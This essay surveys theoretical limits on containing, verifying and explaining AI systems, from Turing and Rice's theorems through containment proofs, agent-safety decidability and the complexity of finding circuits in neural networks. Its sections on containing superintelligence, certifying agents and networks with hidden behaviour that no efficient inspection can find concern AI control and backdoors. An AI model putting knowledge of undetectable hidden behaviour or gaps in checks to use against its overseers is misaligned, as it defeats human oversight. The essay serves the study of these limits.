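The broadest proofs that people apply to AI are about computer programs in general. Turing's halting theorem and Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 extension of it show that no single method can answer certain questions about every program. Several authors have concluded from these theorems that nobody can contain, predict or explain advanced AI. The theorems are true, but a trained network is one particular program, and it is usually more limited than the theorems require.

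### From halting to almost everything else

The halting theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm, D, existed, a programmer could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. G then loops forever if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever". When G is given its own text, either answer from D is wrong, so D can't exist.

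Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property concerns behaviour if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Take the property of outputting 7 for at least one input. Given any program M and input i, we can write a wrapper that ignores its own input, runs M on i and, if that run ever ends, outputs 7. The wrapper has the property exactly when M stops on i, so a method for deciding the property would also decide halting, which is impossible. For a different property, the wrapper imitates some program that has it instead of outputting 7. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the wrapper imitates one that lacks it.)

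Rice's theorem therefore covers only what a program outputs, whereas a faithful explanation must also match how it gets there.

### Containing every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply the halting theorem to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They grant that harm has been perfectly defined, then describe a program that runs any chosen computation in isolation and harms people if the computation ends. This program is harmful exactly when the computation stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether harm will follow. No algorithm can contain every program either, because containment, as they define it, means blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence could simulate any other program and that its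 input includes the state of the world.

Yampolskiy, who is also pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. The software that runs Python scripts can simulate any other program, given enough memory, so no checker can predict what every Python script will do. Programmers still understand many individual scripts. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves point out that people are confident that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, though nobody has proved it. They doubt that this confidence should extend to superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be specific to superintelligence, because the theorem applies equally to the phone.

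One of their own examples now shows how little undecidability implies about a particular case. The busy beaver problem is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no algorithm solves it for every size. When they wrote, the answer for machines with five states was unknown, partly because nobody could prove that about 40 of them run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The winner was the record-holder from 1989, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps.

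People can also understand a program without being able to predict it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it was still unresolved in November 2026. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody can say for certain that the safe will stay shut, even though the program is about as transparent as a program can be. Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstacle to certifying programs is "adversarial rather than typical". Trained networks are not random programs either, so this doesn't show that they are easy to certify, only that the theorem can't show they are hard to certify.

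Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They hold that misalignment is mathematically inevitable once models are general enough, and they too assume that such models can carry out any computation.

### Yampolskiy's case for unexplainable decisions

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He grants that simple systems, such as a tic-tac-toe program, are explainable, but argues that some decisions of a superintelligence never will be.

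Yampolskiy reasons that a useful explanation must be shorter than the model and still contain everything relevant. He then relies on the same count that applied to the coin-toss tables, which doesn't show that any particular trained network is incompressible. He also demands too much from the explanation of a single decision. He imagines a network that considers 100 facts about a loan applicant, and objects that if the bank mentions only the one or two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate because the others contributed too. But suppose the network refuses everyone with the applicant's income and debt, whatever the other 98 facts are. Telling the applicant so would be short and completely accurate, even though it leaves out most of the model. Whether such a statement exists depends on the network and the applicant.

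Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that an algorithm can list leaves some truths unproved. He argues that if we match decisions with conjectures and explanations with proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, which seems to defeat the argument. "The network refuses this application" is a statement about a finite calculation, and doing the calculation proves it, whereas the truths that Gödel showed to be unprovable are about infinitely many numbers.

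His remaining arguments compare minds of different power. Simple abstract machines can't recognise some patterns that more powerful ones can, and he thinks humans would be similarly limited compared with a superintelligence. But he concedes that humans and a superintelligence are both finite, and that the difference would disappear if people had unlimited time, so this is opacity of scale. He also compares explaining a superintelligence's decisions to us with explaining quantum physics to a small child, and suggests that some concepts may require an IQ above 250. That would be opacity of concepts, but the analogy isn't evidence that such concepts exist.

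### A network has finitely many inputs

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and reads a limited number of them at a time. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000. The number of full-length inputs is

$$100{,}000^{1000} = (10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000},$$

and shorter inputs add only about 0.001% to that. On each input, the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. We can therefore decide whether it ever gives a certain word the highest probability by running it on every input. The same method answers every yes-or-no question about its outputs, so none of these questions is undecidable.

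Nobody could test all $10^{5000}$ inputs. If every atom in the observable universe, roughly $10^{80}$ of them, had been a computer testing a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about $4 \times 10^{106}$ inputs, less than one in $10^{4893}$ of the total. The obstacle is intractability, and it applies only to testing inputs one by one. If engineers add a line of code that blocks a word, anyone who reads that line can tell that no input will produce the word. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out a more general shortcut in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Many networks act as a simple linear formula within each of many regions of possible inputs, so a checker can go through the regions instead of the inputs. There may still be far too many regions to check, and many questions about networks are NP-hard.

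In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) worked out the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases for transformer encoders. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and an encoder, in their version, reads a text and accepts or rejects it. They asked whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder accepts at least one text.

| What the encoder may do | Can an algorithm always decide? |
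|---|---|
| Calculate with exact numbers, on texts of any length | No |
| Use more bits per number as the text gets longer, with no limit on length | No |
| Read only texts up to a given length | Yes |
| Use a fixed number of bits per number, on texts of any length | Yes |

Real networks use a fixed number of bits. But Sälzer and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of the problem in the last row, whether or not P equals NP.

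Even with a complete list of its outputs, a network would remain mostly opaque. The list would show whether the network ever produces a certain word, but not why, and it would be vastly longer than the network itself.

### When the limits come off

Undecidability returns when a network is part of a program that has no limits. An AI agent is typically a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run something, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program on its input and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the harmless program will stop, which no algorithm can do for every input if the program is powerful enough. Yet the agent's two instructions are easy to understand.

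Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable if a checker can recognise a dangerous request and there are limits on the number of entries in the agent's context, the size of each entry and the running time of its tools. The agent must then either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a checker can determine whether it is safe by running it for long enough. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem undecidable again. Real agents normally have all three, but the problem can still be intractable. A tester who sees only the agent's choices, and not its code, may have to try every possible context. With ten possible values for each entry and room for ten entries, that can take 10,000,000,009 queries.

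Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems so that they always halt, for instance by adding a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps. They also suggest a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned. It does make alignment decidable, given a program that judges outputs, but writing that program is the main difficulty. They also want the limits to be small enough to matter in practice, because a system with only a megabit of memory is finite but, at $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, has too many states to search.

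Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of solution, arguing that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation. But programmers routinely use such languages to write programs that are easy to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a better objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true of all finite structures. So keeping systems finite doesn't provide a general method for guarantees that cover every finite system, including whatever an AI that rewrites itself might become. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the problem is at worst intractable for one fixed finite system.

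A self-modifying AI might therefore need a new proof after each change. Its engineers could refuse any change without a proof, but they would lose some safe changes, and the loss could be large. Franco and Gershenson prove that every certification method that never approves an unsafe agent also fails to approve some safe ones. But Turing and Rice ruled out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program, so one that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible.

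### Wolfram's irreducible computations

A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after many steps is to work through all of them. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training finds irreducible computations that happen to give the right results, so we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a learned system does. His claim is closest to opacity of incompressibility.

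Wolfram's evidence comes from simplified models of learning, many of them based on cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In one experiment, Wolfram let each cell use either of two rules, numbered 4 and 146, at each step. He wanted a pattern that started from one black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. He changed the choice of rule at one random place at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse. This worked, but most of the solutions looked complicated and had no recognisable mechanism.

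Wolfram points out that the same task has a very simple solution. Rule 4 preserves a lone black cell and rule 146 erases it, so the solution uses rule 4 everywhere except for one use of rule 146 at the right moment. Random changes rarely find this solution. The experiment is good evidence that learning can miss a simple mechanism when one exists, but Wolfram inferred that the solutions were irreducible by looking at them and did not prove it. Networks that learn from language by small adjustments to billions of weights may also behave differently.

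Even if a process is irreducible, we can often answer questions about it that don't require every detail. Under rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random. But in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes, counted a group as black only if all three cells were, and looked at every third step. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black. This works because three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row, so long black runs lose a cell at each end at every step. If we start with 1,001 black cells in a row and white everywhere else, we know without simulating it that there will be no three black cells in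 a row after 500 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, although some of these were no simpler to predict than the original. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to be irreducible (nobody has proved that rule 146 is), and the only easily predicted description they found for it is trivial, because it tracks a pattern that never appears after the start. But they also described an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side, which is irreducible as a whole even though the rule 128 part alone is easy to predict.

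Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains such "pockets of computational reducibility", but he doubts that the pockets in learned systems will match the questions people care about. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from irreducibility, and the only way to find out for a particular network is to look for the pockets.

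## Proofs that explaining a network is computationally hard

Testing a network on every input takes far too long, so complexity theorists have asked whether faster methods exist. For many questions about explanations, they have proved that no method is fast on every network, assuming P ≠ NP or a similar conjecture. These theorems concern opacity of scale, because in each case an answer exists and may be short.

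### A logic puzzle inside a network

Verifying a network means determining whether it has some property, such as never giving a certain output, on every allowed input. A standard proof that this is NP-hard turns any 3-SAT problem into a network whose units apply $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative totals with zero.

Take three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and two conditions. The first is that at least one of the three is true. The second is that $x$ is false, $y$ is false or $z$ is true. Each condition gets one unit, which outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds:

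$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y-z),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-z-1).$$

Unit $a$ outputs 1 only when all three variables are 0. Unit $b$ outputs 1 only when $x$ and $y$ are 1 and $z$ is 0, the one case that breaks the second condition. A final unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, which is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For example, the input (1, 0, 0) makes $a$ and $b$ both 0, so the network outputs 1. The input (1, 1, 0) makes $b$ equal to 1, so the network outputs 0.

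The same construction works for any number of conditions. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 conditions becomes a network with 1,000 inputs and 4,001 units, and a computer can write out the weights almost instantly. The network can output 1 exactly when some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the formula. A fast method for deciding whether a network can ever output 1 would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every problem in NP.

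Real networks usually accept fractions, which would ruin this encoding. If every variable is ½, the three terms of each condition add up to 1½, no condition counts as failing, and the network outputs 1 even for a formula that nothing satisfies. The repair is to subtract a penalty for each variable inside the final unit:

$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1).$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, the penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere else. The output therefore reaches 1 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds, so verification is still NP-hard.

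Anyone who has the formula can say what each unit in this network does, but may still not know whether the output ever reaches 1. The hardness is a property of that question rather than of the network, since other questions about the same network are easy to answer.

### Which inputs decided the answer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of analysis to explanations of single decisions. They studied, among others, the *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are. In their example, having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is enough for a journal's automatic system to reject a paper.

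"Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity" compares ReLU networks with two models that people usually find easier to interpret: perceptrons, which have no hidden layer, and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. All the inputs are yes or no.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
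| Are these inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Most researchers believe it contains harder problems than NP does, because even checking a proposed choice means showing that no response defeats it. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions.

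A small perceptron shows why most entries in the perceptron column are easy. Suppose it answers yes when $5p+3q+2r+s$ is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1. The total is lowest when every unfixed input is 0. Fixing $p$ and $q$ at 1 therefore guarantees a total of at least 8, so they are a sufficient reason for the answer, while no single input guarantees more than 5. With any perceptron, we can rank the inputs by how much they help and fix them in that order until the answer is guaranteed.

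In a network with a hidden layer, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so ranking the inputs no longer works. To see the difficulty, suppose the puzzle network outputs 0 on some input. The claim that no input values are needed to guarantee this answer is true exactly when the network never outputs 1, which means that no input satisfies the formula.

These results mostly agree with the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but they don't produce a single ranking. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, and counting is as hard for a perceptron as for a deep network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability. It measures how a computer's work grows with the size of the model, so a method could be fast and still return a list of inputs too long for anyone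 to use.

Finding an explanation, checking it and proving it the shortest can require very different amounts of computation. Finding some sufficient reason requires none, because the complete input is always one. We can shorten it by trying to drop each input in turn, using a verification program to check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the answer. With 100 inputs this takes 100 checks, each of which may be slow, and at the end none of the remaining inputs can be dropped.

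The resulting explanation may still be far from the shortest. Suppose every input is on, and a model outputs yes if input A is on or if inputs B to K are all on. If we drop A first, we end up with the ten inputs B to K and can't drop any more, though A alone would have been enough. To prove that an explanation is the shortest, we have to show that every smaller set of inputs fails.

Checking a sufficient reason has a further difficulty. If NP ≠ coNP, which most researchers also believe, then some true statements of the form "these five inputs guarantee the answer" have no short proof in any proof system that a computer can check quickly. The explanation fits on one line, but the evidence for it doesn't, even if a superintelligent helper supplies it. (The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether surprising behaviour, at least, always has a short explanation.)

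### Which neurons did the work

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what happens inside a network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also make up much of a transformer. The paper defines a circuit as a set of neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are switched off.

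Suppose we want 20 neurons out of 1,000 that are sufficient for one particular input. Checking a proposed set is easy, because we can switch off the other 980 and run the network once. But the number of sets to choose from is

$$\binom{1000}{20}\approx 3.4\times10^{41}.$$

Testing every set of 20 neurons out of 1,000 would take about $10^{25}$ years at a billion tests a second. If we found a circuit of 20 neurons, proving it the smallest would also require ruling out roughly $7\times10^{39}$ smaller sets.

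A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy to solve. There are just as many ways to pick 20 numbers from a list of 1,000, but a laptop can find the 20 largest in an instant by sorting the list. To show that circuit discovery has no such shortcut, we need a proof like the one for verification.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network only on given inputs (a *local* circuit). If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input (a *global* circuit), the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Several related problems are also NP-hard, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, and finding a small set that produces a chosen answer when we overwrite its activations with those from another input (patching).

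They think the gap between local and global circuits partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but fails on other inputs. In many of these cases, a simpler explanation is that nobody tested those other inputs. The theorem shows that no fast method could have covered all of them for every network.

Another hope is that only extreme cases are hard, such as very deep networks or very large circuits. Some NP-hard problems do become manageable when one quantity is small. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*, gives the example of vertex cover, which in a social network means choosing $k$ people so that every friendship includes at least one of them. A simple method takes about $2^k$ steps times a fixed power of $n$, the number of people. If $k$ is 20 and that power is 1, a network of 1,000 people needs about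 a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

Problems with such an algorithm are *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in the class FPT. Finding a clique, a group of $k$ people among $n$ who are all friends with one another, seems not to be in FPT. Trying every group takes a number of steps that grows like $n^k$, and no known method confines the explosive growth to $k$. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] implies that no such method exists. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as clique in this sense.

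Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs and largest weight are all small, and so is the circuit. Limiting the search to circuits of 20 neurons in a shallow network therefore doesn't make it feasible in general. Barceló and colleagues had proved that greater depth makes some questions about inputs harder, and took this as evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable. But Adolfi and colleagues found that looking for a small sufficient reason is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

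Settling for a circuit that is close to the smallest doesn't generally help either. Unless the underlying conjectures are false, no fast algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and there is some percentage margin that no fast algorithm can always meet. These results alone don't rule out a fast algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, twice the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast algorithms that are right with high probability, or in all but a few cases. Those few cases are counted among all possible networks, so an algorithm that fails this standard could still work on every network that anyone has trained.

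### What fast methods can find

Some questions about a network's internals are easy to answer. We can find every neuron that responds strongly to each picture in one set and weakly to each picture in another by running the network on the pictures and reading its activations. We can also test whether removing any combination of neurons from a short list changes the network's answer on a given input. A list of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all.

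Adolfi and colleagues also describe a weaker kind of circuit that a fast method can always find. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the network's answer and contains at least one known neuron whose removal from the circuit changes that answer. To find one, we put the neurons in some order and switch off the first half. If the answer stays the same, we switch off more, and if it changes, we switch some back on. Because the whole network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, there must be a point in the order where switching off one more neuron changes the answer. Halving the range with each test finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests.

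The method guarantees nothing about the other neurons in the circuit, most of which may be unnecessary. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. Part 1 copies $x_2$. Parts 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$. Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output always equals $x_2$.

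| Grade | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit in the network is smaller | Part 1 |

The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 looks minimal if we remove one part at a time, but removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves part 1, which works on its own. The circuit made of parts 2 and 4 fails if we remove either part, yet it is a needlessly roundabout explanation of a network that just copies an input. A correct circuit with no unnecessary parts may therefore not be the simplest explanation.

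Many practical tools remove one component at a time and keep each removal that does little harm. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such tools are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why they often give interesting results and why the circuits they find are sometimes bloated or vary from run to run.

### Averages and unnecessary inputs

Looking at every input can also make an explanation easier to find, if it only has to be right on average. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied sufficient reasons that only have to preserve the answer with a certain probability.

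To see why a single decision can be hard to explain, suppose a model reads two dials, each equally likely to be at any setting from 0 to 9. It outputs no if exactly one dial is at 0, and yes otherwise. Both dials are at 0, so it outputs yes. We want to explain this with a set of dials that, when fixed at 0, keeps the output at yes at least 80% of the time. Fixing both dials does so every time. Fixing only one keeps the output at yes 10% of the time, since the other dial also has to be at 0. Fixing neither keeps it at yes 82% of the time, because only 18 of the 100 combinations give a no. A method that starts with both dials and tries to drop one at a time gets stuck immediately, although it could have dropped both.

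A global explanation is judged by how well the inputs it names determine the answer across all cases. In the dial example, we can draw a random case and then a second one with the same values for the named inputs. The two answers agree about 70% of the time if we name no dials, 82% if we name one, and always if we name both. Bassan and colleagues proved that the average rate of agreement never falls as an explanation names more inputs. Dropping one input at a time therefore can't get stuck in the same way, and it ends with a set from which no more inputs can be removed.

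For a fixed collection of examples, this gives a polynomial-time method that works even for neural networks. A fast method can also get within a constant factor of the smallest global explanation. For single decisions, the corresponding problem is still NP-hard, and Bassan and colleagues proved that no fast method has a bounded error in the size of its explanations. From a global explanation, a bank can learn which facts its model generally relies on in those examples, but not necessarily why a particular applicant was refused.

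*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers when we can remove an input from a system without changing any of its decisions. Proving that a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete when the system is described by a compact set of instructions. To see why, we can add to the puzzle network an extra input, $s$, and a last unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{output}+s-1)$. If $s$ is 0, the result is always 0, and if $s$ is 1, the result is the old output. So $s$ is unnecessary exactly when the old network never outputs 1.

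Simas also gives the example of a classifier that reads handwritten digits as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 different test inputs, but reproducing every decision on all $4^{16}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, required fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in what the smaller set leaves out and get different answers. Because the classifier was a decision tree, Simas could compare its final branches instead of testing billions of inputs. Selecting inputs can be harder still when some combinations never occur. For example, if two sensors always agree, we can keep either one. With such restrictions, choosing the best set within a budget is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete in general.

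### What the refutation of ETH changed

Two separate algorithms for 3-SAT, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, in a run that produced 14 million tokens. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether any exist. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

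ETH was a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which implies only that 3-SAT requires more than polynomial time. The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, so they are consistent with P ≠ NP.

The theorems on explanation above did not assume ETH, so they still hold. But people can no longer use ETH to argue for sharper claims about how long explanation must take.

| Claim | Conjecture behind it | Effect of the refutation |
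|---|---|---|
| No method quickly finds a small local circuit, or proves an input unnecessary, in every network | P ≠ NP | None |
| Finding a small sufficient reason is harder for networks than for decision trees | NP ≠ $\Sigma_2^p$ | None |
| Looking for a small circuit in a shallow network is still infeasible in general | FPT ≠ W[1] | The claim stands, but the conjecture has lost one argument in its favour |
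| Finding $k$ suitable neurons takes nearly as long as trying every set of $k$ | ETH | The claim has lost its support |

The results about fast algorithms that make random choices need a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP alone does not rule out such algorithms. The refutation doesn't affect this stronger conjecture either.

ETH implies that clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm, so anyone who believes ETH has a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1]. But as Molter explains, FPT ≠ W[1] can be true even if ETH is false.

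The last claim in the table would have relied on another consequence of ETH, that no algorithm for clique has a running time of the form $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$. Here $o(k)$ is an exponent that becomes negligible compared with $k$, so under ETH, trying every group was essentially the best possible method. A tight enough translation from cliques to circuits would have extended this conclusion to neurons. FPT ≠ W[1] is too weak to replace ETH here, because it would still allow a running time such as $n^{\sqrt{k}}$. For 20 neurons out of 1,000, that is about $10^{13}$ steps, which is feasible. The claim may still be true, since a conclusion can hold even if the assumption used to derive it fails. Szeider has proposed a new conjecture, about cliques in a square grid, that would restore the old bound for cliques.

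*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves every logic problem of length $L$ in time $2^{L^c}$ for any fixed $c$ below 1. The new algorithms don't run this fast. Because a 3-SAT formula can be converted into a network of roughly proportional size, the hypothesis implies that verification takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

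FPT ≠ W[1] also implies a limit on how fast networks can be verified. Molter lists a bound for logic problems whose conditions can be of any length. It rules out algorithms whose running time is subexponential in the number of variables, subject to a technical condition on how we measure "subexponential". The puzzle network can include conditions of any length without extra units, so the same bound applies to checking a network, with the number of yes-or-no inputs in place of the number of variables.

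*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that the new algorithms speed up in theory. It finds no such gain for problems whose solutions have to be connected, because describing a connected solution in logic seems to take too many variables. Computational Complexity makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem. Circuit discovery probably has the same problem. A network of 1,000 neurons has at most $2^{1000}$ circuits, but it can have hundreds of thousands of connections, and a direct translation into 3-SAT needs variables for the arithmetic at each one. The new algorithm's small saving wouldn't make up for the extra variables.

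The new algorithm saves almost no time at practical sizes. Suppose the exponent in its running time is exactly $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, with logarithms to base 2. For 65,536 variables, the exponent is still $n$, the same as for trying every possibility. It falls to half of $n$ only at $2^{256}$ variables, or about $10^{77}$. The actual algorithm is much worse. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's best version remains an exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and that the simpler version in the main text of the company's paper remains one below $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use.

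### From worst cases to trained networks

A worst-case theorem guarantees that any fast method fails on some networks. The puzzle networks show how this can happen, since somebody built a hard logic problem into them. Networks trained on photographs or text are made differently, and none of these theorems implies that they are equally hard to explain. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while ordinary solvers work well on the problems people care about.

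Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to explain, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing tools often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. These failures don't show that the structure is absent, because a tool with a poor method or a weak test can fail where a better one would succeed.

The experiments by Hadad and colleagues are a good illustration. They took small image classifiers from a competition for verification programs and removed components one at a time. In one version, they tested each removal on sample images. In the other, they joined the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image, and asked a verification program to prove that the outputs would stay close for every image in a small region around each sample. The components were single neurons in the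 digit classifier and filters in the others. (A filter is a group of units that look for the same small pattern all over an image.)

| Classifier | Average circuit from samples | Samples-only circuits that held throughout the region | Average circuit with proof | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 13 neurons | 19.2% | 16 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 filters | 46.5% | 19 filters | 50 minutes |
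| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 29 filters | 27.6% | 30 filters | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 6 filters | 9.5% | 7 filters | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits found from samples were unfaithful somewhere in the region, as Adolfi and colleagues would expect. But the same networks also contained circuits that could be proven faithful, which were only slightly larger and took less than an hour to find on average. In these cases, the sampled circuits were unfaithful because the test was weak, and searching for faithful ones was feasible.

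In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the neurons outside the circuit take any values they could have on nearby images, instead of setting them to zero. The circuits with proofs had between 5 and 66 components on average, and the slowest took about 90 minutes.

Hadad and colleagues could sometimes prove that a circuit was the smallest possible. Their method looks for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Under suitable conditions, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. So if we find three blocking sets, no two of which share a component, every working circuit must have at least three components. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is NP-hard, but standard solvers often do it quickly. In some runs, this selection was the same size as a circuit they had already found, so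 no smaller circuit could work.

These guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images, and each circuit is for only one batch of images, so they don't explain how a network behaves on all inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. We can also know which 16 neurons are enough without knowing what they compute or whether a person could understand it. Even if these methods worked on every network trained in the ordinary way, that success wouldn't extend to all networks, because under standard cryptographic assumptions networks can exist with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection finds.

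## Whether surprising behaviour always has a short explanation

The hardness theorems are about explanations that exist but take too long to find or check. Some networks may have no short explanation, but the counting argument about coin-toss tables can't show that a trained network is one of them.

### Networks that know about balloons

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a trained network is about as incompressible as the world it learned from. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. The extra information came from the training pictures. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns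 often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from one another, so each has to be stored separately. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

Behaviour in simpler domains can have a short explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that communicating a working model of something as complicated as image recognition is probably hopeless, though they allow that people may one day understand a network that recognises images.

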